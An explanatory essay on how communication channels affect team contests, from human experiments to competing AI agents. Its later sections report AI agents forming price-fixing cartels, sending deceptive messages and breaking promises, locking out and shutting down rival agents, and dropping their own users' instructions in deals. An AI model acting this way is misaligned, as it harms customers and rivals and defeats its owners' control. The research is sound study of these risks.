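Students who could talk had eight minutes to chat in each of the first two rounds and four minutes in each later round. Sutter and Strassmair predicted that people would do what was best for everyone they could talk to.

| Who could talk | Predicted effort | Average effort | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 62.5 | 58.13 | 46.42 |
| Each person with one member of the rival team | 25 | 59.69 | 46.54 |
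| Teammates only | 100 | 89.32 | 50.08 |
| All six people, in one chat | 75 | 75.79 | 50.44 |
| Each person chose who would read each message | 75 to 100 | 81.34 | 49.36 |

In the tournament, talk among teammates raised effort by more than half, and earnings rose too. In Cason and colleagues' weakest-link contest, private talk had cut earnings by about half. The results differed because effort in this tournament produced something, and people who could not talk put in less effort than was best for the six as a group.

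Most of the rise in earnings seems to have come from more even effort. If everyone in a version had chosen its average effort, expected earnings would have been 53.4 points without talk and 54.2 with talk among teammates, a difference of 0.8 points. The measured difference was 3.7 points. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so three people who each choose 60 pay less in total than three who choose 30, 60 and 90, though both teams produce the same output. Talk reduced the typical spread of efforts within a team from about 13 points to less than 4. Teammates who discussed a common effort agreed on one about 85% of the time, and they broke about one agreement in ten, most often in the last round.

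The gain might not have lasted. Effort in the teams with a private chat kept rising and reached 97 by round 9. If everyone worked that hard, each would expect about 51 points, less than in equilibrium.

### A private line to one rival

Talk between the teams changed nothing when it was the only talk available. Each person had a private line to one member of the other team and could not write to teammates. The prediction of 25 assumes that the two people on a line would look after each other and ignore everyone else. If both cut their effort from 62.5 to 25, their teams' chances of winning would stay the same. Each would lose about 19 points of revenue but save about 33 in costs, a net gain of 14 points. Their four teammates would also lose about 19 points each, with no say in the deal.

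Only 1.4% of efforts were within 2.5 of 25, although 61% of these students later said they had tried to coordinate with the other team. One likely reason is that nobody could check whether a rival had kept a promise, because students saw the rival team's total output, which included luck, but not each rival's effort. A student whose partner kept the promise could also earn about 10 points more by going back up to about 50.

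The messages suggest that many people didn't try to make such a deal. Proposals about effort were rare. The most common topic Sutter and Strassmair counted, complaints about the writer's own teammates, came up in 13% of cases. These students were also more likely to want a different team than those who could talk to their teammates. In the weakest-link contests, talk between rivals did lower effort, but there each group saw the other's lowest effort after every period.

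### When everyone can listen

With all six people in one chat, average effort was almost exactly 75, the level that was best for both teams together. The average makes the result look better than it was, because only 8% of choices were within 2.5 of 75. The most common choice was 100, at 31%, followed by 80, 50 and 60. Some teams chose high effort and others chose low effort, and the two roughly balanced.

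Both tendencies appear in the messages. Two assistants independently sorted the messages by topic and agreed only moderately before settling their differences, so the figures are rough. In the public chat, effort was about 11 points higher when team members wrote about beating the other team, and about 4 points lower when someone appealed to everyone not to compete. In 9% of cases, people also talked about keeping their team's plans secret, although the other team could read everything they wrote.

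Teams can keep secrets more easily when they can choose who reads their messages. When teams had both a private chat and a public chat that the other team could read, every team used its private chat in every round, but the public chat was active in only 46% of rounds, often just for a greeting. In 8% of cases, members planned to lie to the other team about what they would do, and their efforts were about 10 points higher in those cases. Afterwards, 36% said they had tried to cooperate with the other team, compared with 80% of those who had only the public chat.

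Average effort was 70.0 when the two teams used the shared chat to agree on joint action and 84.2 when they did not. The players' expected earnings at those two levels are almost the same, at 56.0 and 55.4 points, but the lower effort would have been a loss to anyone else who benefited from the output.

Proposals to take turns winning were associated with the largest drops in effort, about 9 points in the public chat and 36 when people could choose their audience. The second figure is less reliable because only 5% of the discussions in that version included such a proposal. When effort affects only the chance of winning, the side due to lose should spend nothing, but here an idle team produces nothing. If one team worked at 75 while the other stopped, the six people would earn 28 points each on average, half of what they would earn if everyone worked at 75.

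The two teams could take turns winning while both kept working. If the members of one team chose 88 and the members of the other chose 62, luck would be unlikely to change the winner, and average earnings would be about 54.6 points. They would earn slightly more on average if everyone chose 75 and luck decided the winner.

### The same contest with different stakes

Sutter and Strassmair then ran smaller tournaments with teams of two and different payoffs. In one, effort cost more and luck mattered less, so the rivalry raised equilibrium effort to 42.6, above the 29 that was best for the four players together. Lower effort was therefore a saving. A chat that all four could read cut average effort only slightly, from 46.8 to 44.0, but average earnings rose from 8.5 to 22.3 points.

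In another contest, where output was worth more, an effort of 55 would have been best for everyone. People who could not talk were close to that, at 51.3. Private talk among teammates raised effort to 66.6 and left their earnings unchanged. Two contests that look alike could therefore need communication channels with opposite effects, because one produces too little effort and the other too much.

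### An employer outside the chat

Students in these tournaments kept everything they produced, whereas in a company some of the value goes to the employer. Suppose that each unit of effort in the main experiment had also earned an employer half a point. Each unit would then be worth 2 points in total, and the best effort level would be 100. Average effort was 75.79 with public chat and 89.32 with private team chats, so public chat would produce about 5 points less per person.

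Harbring (2006), in *The effect of communication in incentive systems*, studied a contest where the employer loses much more. According to Sutter and Strassmair, two people each chose a costly effort, and whoever chose more won a fixed prize. When they could exchange e-mails first, they chose only about a quarter of the effort that people chose without communication, so the employer got much less work for the same prize.

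Harbring also tested communication under team pay, where e-mail led to similarly stable cooperation. An employer wants that cooperation when colleagues are working together, but not when they are competing and have agreed to do less. When people could communicate only in a limited way, they tended to cheat each other more in the tournament than under team pay.

Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, found a similar split in an experiment on how headquarters allocates money within a company. With profit sharing, anonymous chat improved coordination and reduced misallocation. With the Groves mechanism, a payment rule designed to make honest reporting each person's best choice, participants used the chat to collude. Headquarters did better with profit sharing, although the Groves mechanism is superior in theory.

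Sutter and Strassmair advise companies that run team tournaments to help teammates talk to one another and to limit talk between the teams. Their example is Sony Music, whose record labels compete for funding. The labels' promotion departments hold weekly conference calls, and headquarters typically schedules them all for the same time. Sutter and Strassmair suggest this might be meant to keep the labels from coordinating, but have no direct evidence of the motive.

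Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2009) argue in *Shut Up and Fish* that the teams' private chats served employers rather than members, who worked too hard in order to win. Average earnings don't support this, since teams that could talk earned slightly more, but the rise in effort towards 97 suggests that members might eventually have lost out.

### Fishing from the same pool

In the experiment that Buckley and colleagues ran, the people who suffer from one group's private conversation are the other groups. They describe it more fully in *The Effects of Communication on the Partnership Solution to the Commons*. Twelve people share a resource such as a fishing ground. In each round everyone has 28 units of effort to divide between fishing and another activity, which pays a fixed 3.25 lab dollars a unit. If the twelve put a total of X units into fishing, each unit returns

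32.5 − 0.09375X

lab dollars. Every extra unit therefore lowers the return on everyone else's fishing. The twelve earn the most when X is 156, but self-interested people who keep their own catch would each put in 24 units, for a total of 288.

Free-riding can solve this problem. Suppose the twelve form three groups of four, and the members of each group share their catch equally. A member who fishes harder keeps only a quarter of the extra catch, so everyone fishes less, and total effort in equilibrium is exactly 156 units. But if the members of each group talk and act as one, each group puts in 78 units and the total rises to 234.

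Buckley and colleagues tested 12 versions with 576 students, and the average totals were close to these predictions.

| Who could talk | Everyone keeps their own catch | Fixed groups of four share the catch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 284 | 150 |
| All twelve people | 263 | 165 |
| Members of each group | – | 228 |
| Members of each group, and also all twelve | – | 211 |

In the groups that shared their catch, private talk reduced average earnings over 15 rounds by about 15%, from 4,174 lab dollars to 3,528. Members were doing what was best for their own group, but each group's extra fishing lowered the catch of the eight people outside it. A channel for all twelve people reduced total fishing from 228 to 211, still far above the best level.

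Without sharing, talk among all twelve also did little. It lowered the total by only about 8%, probably because any one of them could spoil an agreement by fishing more. Sharing the catch without talk worked much better. Japanese fishing enterprises that pool their catch likewise get more fish for their effort than others in the same area, according to Buckley and colleagues, although they may differ in other ways too.

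The researchers also separated the people who talk from the people who share. Students kept the same chat partners throughout, but the computer put them into new, anonymous sharing groups every round. The total was 167, not significantly different from 156. A manager who can't keep sharing partners from talking could form fewer, larger groups instead. Buckley and colleagues calculate that two groups of six that each act as one would put in 208 units, compared with 234 for three groups of four. Without talk, though, groups of six would fish far too little, about 92 units in all, so the best group size depends on whether the members will talk.

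### Sellers and their customers

Price competition is also a contest, in which sellers give up money to win customers. The customers keep that money, so a truce between sellers costs customers money. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, put 168 students into markets of two, four, six or eight sellers, who all offered the same product and had no production costs. In each period, 300 simulated customers bought one unit each from the cheapest seller if the price was at most 100. Sellers who tied for the lowest price split the market. In a single period, self-interested sellers would undercut one another until the price reached 0 or 1.

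The sellers first competed for 29 periods without talking. Then they could chat for a minute before each of the next 24.

| Number of sellers | Average price without talk | Average price with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Talk raised the price in all 24 markets. It raised it most in markets with four sellers, because two sellers could keep prices fairly high without talking, while six or eight found agreements harder to maintain. With four sellers, each customer paid about 75 more. The simulated customers bought at any price up to 100, so talk only moved money from buyers to sellers. In most real markets, some people would stop buying at the higher price, and the sellers would gain less than the buyers lost.

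The sellers settled their rivalry much as groups do in a lottery contest. When they succeeded, they usually all charged 100. In five markets they took turns, with one seller charging 99 and winning all the customers while the others charged 100, and no seller ever broke the rotation. They also used the chat to repair agreements. In 8 of the 19 cases where a seller undercut an agreed price of 100, the price stayed at 99 or above in the next period.

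Closing the channel didn't restore competition. In six more markets of four sellers, people could talk in the first part of the experiment but not in the second. The average price in the second part was 67.0, compared with 6.0 among sellers who had not yet been able to talk. The difference is very large but, with six markets in each group, falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. An organiser who wants rivals to keep competing may therefore need to close a channel before they first use it.

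Competition law in most countries bans talk about prices between competitors. The Berlin School of Economics reports a later experiment in which explicit communication led firms to raise prices jointly, but indirect communication did not. This supports distinguishing between the two kinds of communication.

### Peace or collusion?

Rivals who agree that "you win this time and I win next time" can be ending a wasteful fight or cheating a customer. The agreement is a peaceful settlement if any harm falls only on the people who make it, and collusion if they save themselves effort by harming someone who had no say. Telling the two apart requires knowing who pays for the effort, who gains from it, and who is absent from the conversation.

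If two towns agree to stop lobbying for the road budget, the residents who campaigned get their evenings back. The county, which had no part in the agreement, loses only if the lobbying gave it useful information about which roads need work.

The people left out of a deal may also be on the negotiators' own side. If two rivals in Sutter and Strassmair's tournament had used their private messages to agree to slack off, the four teammates who could not see the messages would have been worse off. A deal between two leaders can harm their followers in the same way, even when both leaders call it peace.

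Lower effort can also be a loss in one part of a contest and a saving in another. In the early 1990s, electric utilities offered $30 million to the first company to build a refrigerator that used less power and no chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The companies paid for the research, but the utilities, the buyers and the wider public also stood to gain from it, and they would have had no part in any talks between the companies. An agreement to slow down would have been collusion. But several laboratories probably duplicated some of the research, and an agreement to share results could have saved that money without delaying the refrigerator. Before allowing such rivals to talk, an organiser would need to know which agreement they were likely to make.

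## What does this imply for channels among competing AI agents?

Firms now hand work to AI agents, programs built on language models that can plan, write messages and spend money with little supervision. Some firms run their agents in teams, which may compete with rival firms' teams for customers, contracts and computing time. Whoever sets up a team must decide which agents can write to which others, so the four communication arrangements from the laboratory become software settings.

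No published experiment appears to have varied the channels within and between teams of AI agents competing in a contest. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed comparisons of language models with people in strategic games and found none that used the lottery rule or the rule that gives the prize to the highest spender. Any forecast of what competing agent teams would spend therefore rests on the experiments with people. Studies of AI agents have measured narrower things, namely how agents fight over something scarce, what rival sellers do when they can write to one another, how well agents keep promises, and what talk adds inside a team.

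### Fights over something scarce

Agents with no way to coordinate can waste a lot of effort. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They soon wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The extra requests were wasted, like the two towns' lobbying.

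In another test, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program on the same server in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although some of these agents locked the others out first. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

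Many of the truces came from talk that nobody had arranged. Agents left notes explaining their instructions, apologising and asking for a human to step in. Part of the conflict was a misunderstanding about motives. Talk between groups of people also worked best in this kind of conflict, in Bornstein and Gilula's game of fear.

Some agents overspend when they bid. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a game of bidding and bluffing, the best agents paid 600 to 750 coins for each set of four cards, while a weak one paid 1,193. One model raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds with nobody bidding against it. Three rule-based programs never overbid.

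Agents can also restrain their spending. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), they bid for shares of a network's capacity. In the standard version of this game, a bidder's share of the capacity equals its share of all the bids, just as its chance of winning does under the lottery rule. When the prompts covered several rounds and described a situation in which everyone could gain, the agents tended to cooperate instead of settling at the equilibrium. They signalled with low bids, so the bids served as a channel. The result depends on the prompts and the models.

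### What rival sellers do with a channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best controlled comparison. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message to all the other sellers every round, and in ten others the sellers had no such channel.

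Agrawal and colleagues then added two kinds of pressure to the version with messages. Under one, an overseer read the messages and the prompt warned sellers that they would lose their licence for collusion. Under the other, a chief executive told sellers that the firm would decommission them if their margins were poor.

| Version | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
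| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages raised the price but not the profit, because sellers who held out for higher prices sold less. Judging from the figures, there were about 79 trades without messages and 43 with them, out of a possible 150. On that rough estimate, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to $410, so the attempted cartel left both sides worse off. The ranges around these averages are wide and overlap, so the fall in profit could be due to chance. The effect of pressure is much clearer. Sellers who feared their own chief executive kept prices near $96 whether or not an overseer was reading their messages.

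Newer models collude more smoothly. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, told each to maximise its own profit and gave them a private channel. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices, and one had argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

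Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, has AI agents run competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. Typically, four agents operate at the same location, each starting with $500, and can email one another privately. The simulation scores each agent on its own profit, and the instructions neither forbid nor encourage collusion. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,583 of these emails from 13 models. It leaves the simulation's team competitions for later work.

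About 12.6% of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or collusion. Collusion made up about a fifth of these, or roughly one email in 38. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 asked Gemini 3 Pro to align prices at $2.50 for standard snacks and $3.00 for water. A single accepted offer is enough to start a cartel. The odds that an agent would send a dishonest or collusive email were 1.65 times as high after it received one from the same rival. Models that earned more on their own did not behave worse.

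The effect of a channel between rivals depends on which models both sides use. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet targets, GPT-6 Astra proposed circular trades that would make its revenue or income look larger, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them. A channel does little harm if one side reliably refuses such proposals, but a firm doesn't choose its rival's model.

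### Do agents keep their word?

A truce under the sum rule requires every member to keep a promise they would gain by breaking. The evidence on agents is mixed. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) links non-binding messages to steadier behaviour in repeated games, but *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises for their own gain.

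O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, compared AI agents with people. Four players fought over a map of 12 territories, each with a secret objective. They could negotiate in private, but nothing enforced their deals. In 82 games with one person and three agents, people kept 65.4% of their agreements. In matched games between agents only, a mixed pool of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI kept 70.2%, not a significant difference. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 77.7%, significantly more than people did, but it also sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations.

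The same game shows why an agent's owner would want a channel. Agents won 22.2% of their games when they could negotiate, but 12.3% when the other players could and they could not. When instructed to deceive if necessary, they won 32.7%.

Models' reliability varies between games even more than these averages suggest. *When Agents Lie* (2026) recorded how often, over ten rounds, models broke commitments they had just stated. In a public goods game, where each player decides how much to put into a common pot, a GPT model broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. A Claude model went from 100% to 8%, while a Llama model stayed near 90% throughout. The order reversed in a game about overusing a shared resource, where the Llama model broke about 10% of its commitments on average, the Claude model 54% and the GPT model 74%. A model's record in one setting is therefore a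 poor guide to whether it will keep a truce in another.

Price agreements seem especially fragile. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals in a July 2026 round of the vending simulation to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then charged $2.14. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke eleven price agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Buyers benefit when sellers break price agreements, but the same habit would also break an agreement to stop wasting effort.

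### What talk adds inside a team

Private team channels can make agents much more capable, and a ban on them could lose that benefit. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), agents played puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Teams that could communicate solved 3.3 to 3.6 times as many games as the same number of independent agents. It took pools of 13 and 33 independent agents to match them. Communication did not replace spending, though. Five communicating agents that each had a fifth of the usual resources did worse than one agent with the full amount.

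The gain from communication depends on the task. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that sending more messages did not improve results. Most messages went from workers to a lead agent that would have received their results anyway. Some teams of the weakest model scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower when they communicated more.

Agents on the same team don't always pool what they know either. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. Each agent had only some of the facts, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models between 17% and 36%, even though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

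Talk also raises cooperation among agents with different interests. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) varied the communication channel within one group of agents, each of which could contribute to the group or hold back.

| Who could read the messages | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| No messages | 59% |
| Private messages only | 70% |
| Public messages | 92% |
| Public and private messages | 92% |

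The agents used private messages to make side deals and unenforceable promises, but in public messages they set norms that they then followed. Google's Gemini cooperated less with only private messages (31.5%) than with no messages (55.5%). In a contest, team members cooperate by spending more, so a public team channel might raise spending more than separate private ones.

A rival may strengthen this effect. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), teams of agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation was highest when the agents met repeatedly and their teams also competed, and most of the increase was in cooperation with teammates. This fits the pattern in human groups, where loyalty within a group grows without reducing conflict with other groups.

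### How agent teams may differ from human groups

The first difference, which is a conjecture, is that AI agents with the same owner may not free-ride. People free-ride because they keep the tokens they don't spend, whereas an agent's owner pays the bill and collects the prize. If the owner tells every agent to maximise the firm's profit, they already share the goal of a group acting as one before they exchange any messages. Free-riding would then not limit their spending as it does in human groups. Agents with separate scores, like those in the vending simulation, may free-ride as people do.

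Copies of one model may also coordinate without talking. Anthropic measured this when its sellers matched prices and when 18 of 30 agents that started a project together gave their separate code branches the same name. But copies don't always cooperate. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, they all settled on one strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. It is unknown whether copies working for rival firms would hold back together or escalate together in a contest.

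Mixing models may weaken tacit deals among agents. Li and colleagues cite *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) as finding that price collusion among AI agents fades when the agents differ as much as they do in real markets. They could not tell from their own data whether agents treat rivals from the same company differently, because the answer depended on which model classified the emails. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, the average price was $89.37 in a market with both GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, compared with $91.44 in an all-GPT market and $88.63 in an all-Claude one.

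Agents may be able to make binding commitments where people could only promise, because software can hold a deposit and release it only if both sides comply. Nobody has tested such an escrow in a contest between agents, but Anthropic observed a simpler form of commitment in the fight over programming languages. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a speed test between the three versions, and the losers handed the program to the winner and dropped what their own users had asked for. The agent working in Rust had looked for a test that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The agreement ended the fight, but the losing agents' users had not consented to it.

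Finally, the owners who pay for the agents' spending are not in the conversation. Pressure from an owner raised prices in Agrawal and colleagues' market, and instructions to deceive raised win rates in O'Neill and colleagues' game, so owners who want to win can easily make their agents compete harder. An owner can also set a hard budget, which is difficult to exceed when it is enforced in software. Such a budget may prevent waste better than any agreement, but this is a conjecture.

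AI agents might overspend less than people. Teo argues that models retrieve the textbook answer to well-known games and lack the extra motives that lead people to depart from it. If so, an agent in a lottery contest should spend roughly the equilibrium amount. The high bids in *Cattle Trade* are evidence against this view, and so are the results of *Not Yet* (2026), where people outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battles.

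### Two teams and one contract

Suppose a city offers a software contract for a fixed fee, which will leave the winning firm $100,000 after the cost of doing the work. Two equal firms each have four agents buy computing time to research and draft a pitch. The lottery rule decides the winner, and the sum rule combines the agents' spending. The table uses the mathematics of Heine and Riedl's contest to give the result for several kinds of behaviour.

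| How the agents behave | Each firm spends | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends, and a fair draw decides | $0 | $50,000 |
| Each agent cares about its own cost and a quarter of the prize | $6,250 | $43,750 |
| Each agent cares about the firm's profit | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| The same, with the 72% excess typical of individual people | $43,000 | $7,000 |

If both owners tell their agents to pursue the firm's profit, each firm spends $25,000, four times as much as it would with agents that kept separate accounts. Neither owner gains by changing the instruction while the other keeps it, because spending $25,000 is the most profitable response to a rival that spends $25,000.

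The forecasts below for the four layouts assume that the agents pursue the firm's profit. They are inferred from the human experiments and the narrower tests on agents.

| Channel | Spending on pitches | Risk to the city |
|---|---|---|
| None | About $25,000 a firm | Low if bids are sealed |
| Private, within each team | About the same, with better pitches | Low |
| Between the rival teams only | Little change for a single contract, lower if the firms meet often | High |
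| Open to both teams, both owners and the city | Lower, if the city accepts the terms | Moderate |

### No channel

Without messages, the four agents of one firm have to guess who will do what. Copies of one model will probably split the budget evenly, which helps, but they may all write the same part of the pitch. The firms can't bargain, so any saving has to come from a rule set by the city. If the city limited each pitch to $5,000 of effort, both firms would spend $5,000 and expect to earn $45,000. The city can't see how much computing time a firm has bought, so a limit on the length of the pitch or the number of drafts would be easier to check.

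If the city lets the firms name their own prices, stopping their agents from talking to each other may not prevent price matching. Anthropic's sellers needed only a public list to match prices. Sealed bids would hide prices during bidding, but agents could still learn from past results once the city publishes them.

### A private channel for each team

Talk within each team should improve what its spending buys, but it should not change the $25,000 target, because all four agents already share it. If both teams improve at the same rate, neither gains an advantage, and the city gets better pitches.

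If only one team can talk, it gains a great deal. If talk made each dollar of its spending count three times as much, for example, both firms would spend $18,750 in equilibrium. The talking team would win three times out of four, and its firm would expect a profit of $56,250 against its rival's $6,250. A firm that gave up its channel while its rival kept one would lose $18,750 of the $25,000 it would expect if both kept theirs. The incentive to keep a private channel is stronger here than in Cason and colleagues' experiment, where talk between teammates did not make a franc of effort count for more.

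If owners score agents separately, private talk within each team should sharply raise spending, as it does among people. Talk could help the agents overcome free-riding and raise each firm's spending from $6,250 towards $25,000. Collusion is unlikely because the rivals are not in the conversation. Each owner should still keep the messages, since teammates in Sutter and Strassmair's tournament used private chats to plan lies to the other team. A hard budget would limit losses if talk leads a team to overspend.

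### A line between the rivals

If the agents can write only to the other firm's agents, they might agree that neither side will spend anything, which would give each firm an expected $50,000. But one agent could break the agreement by spending a few dollars, so with only one contract at stake it would probably fail, as promises did in the game of greed. Firms that bid against each other every month would have more reason to keep the agreement.

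An escrow could close this gap. If each firm deposited $50,000 and forfeited it for breaking the truce, cheating would be unprofitable. Somebody trustworthy would have to check both firms' computing bills. An agent also can't simply trust what a rival says about its own spending. Anthropic tested whether agents learned to discount a source that kept lying to them. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of its Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Two older OpenAI models were also too ready to interpret an attacking leader's speech as self-defence.

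This layout is the most dangerous for the city. If the firms set their own prices, competition can push the $100,000 margin towards zero, but a secret agreement would let them keep it at the city's expense. Taking turns, which worked well in Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori's contest, would mean deciding in advance who wins each contract. Competition authorities call that bid rotation, a form of bid rigging.

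Li and colleagues point out that the law already covers such deals when people make them. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's main treaty treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide customers as unlawful in themselves, even if the agreements break down. Saying that its agent made the deal would probably not help a firm much, although courts have yet to settle how these rules apply to autonomous agents. Escrow makes the problem worse because software might enforce a cartel contract that a court would not.

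Price matching by agents without any agreement is harder to address by law, because competitors are ordinarily allowed to follow one another's prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) examined the plans that agents wrote for themselves in a pricing game. In 9 of 16 cases, GPT-5.2 had adopted a rule to match a rival's lower price, at least within some range. Such a rule reduces what a rival can gain by undercutting, without any messages between the agents.

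The same channel would be much less worrying if both teams belonged to one company and were competing for time on its computers. The company pays for both teams' efforts, so an agreement to take turns leaves no outside buyer worse off. Such an agreement would have spared Anthropic's agents most of their 2.4 million requests. The agents would still have to report truthfully which job was more urgent, or the turns would go to the wrong team.

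### A channel that everyone can read

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* describes collusion as undesirable cooperation in settings such as markets. A private team channel can reduce miscoordination. A channel between rivals can reduce conflict but also makes collusion easier. The argument for an open channel is that it might let rivals avoid conflict while exposing any collusion.

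In the contract example, both teams, both owners and the city would read every message. The firms could propose to keep pitches short, share the cost of a survey of the city's old software, or use one format for their demonstrations, each of which saves duplicated work. They would not be allowed to discuss prices or who should win. If they agreed to spend $5,000 each instead of the equilibrium $25,000, and kept to it, they would save $40,000 in total. The city should check that it isn't losing useful information, because the firms could also save money by agreeing to test their software less.

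Visible messages carry the least risk, but they don't enforce anything. Agents may also signal in ways that a reader of the messages would miss, so the city would need to watch prices and results too. The visible channel would lose most of its value if the teams could also write to each other in private. Even private chats within each team might reduce how much the teams use it, as they did in Sutter and Strassmair's tournament.

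The owners have to consent as well as the agents, because an agent may bargain away its instructions, as the Mythos 5 agents did. But the owners would profit from a cartel, so their consent is not enough, and the city's consent matters most because the city pays.

A neutral mediator could check whether each firm keeps to the spending limit, which neither messages nor consent can do. Unlike the rivals in Eisenkopf's experiment, two firms' agents can't see each other's spending. The city's purchasing office or an independent auditor could receive the bills in confidence and report only whether each firm had stayed within the limit. If the mediator is an AI agent, it should probably run on a different model from either team, since nobody knows whether copies of the same model favour one another in this role.

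Recent proposals would make such an arrangement easier to run. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which came out of a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, calls for standard agent identities and model registries so that people can trace an action to whoever is responsible. A city could then learn whether both bidders use the same model. The memo also calls for continuous monitoring and for tests of how agents behave with other agents, including whether they fight or collude. Before the first real tender, a firm could run its bidding team against a copy under each of the four layouts and measure what the agents spend.
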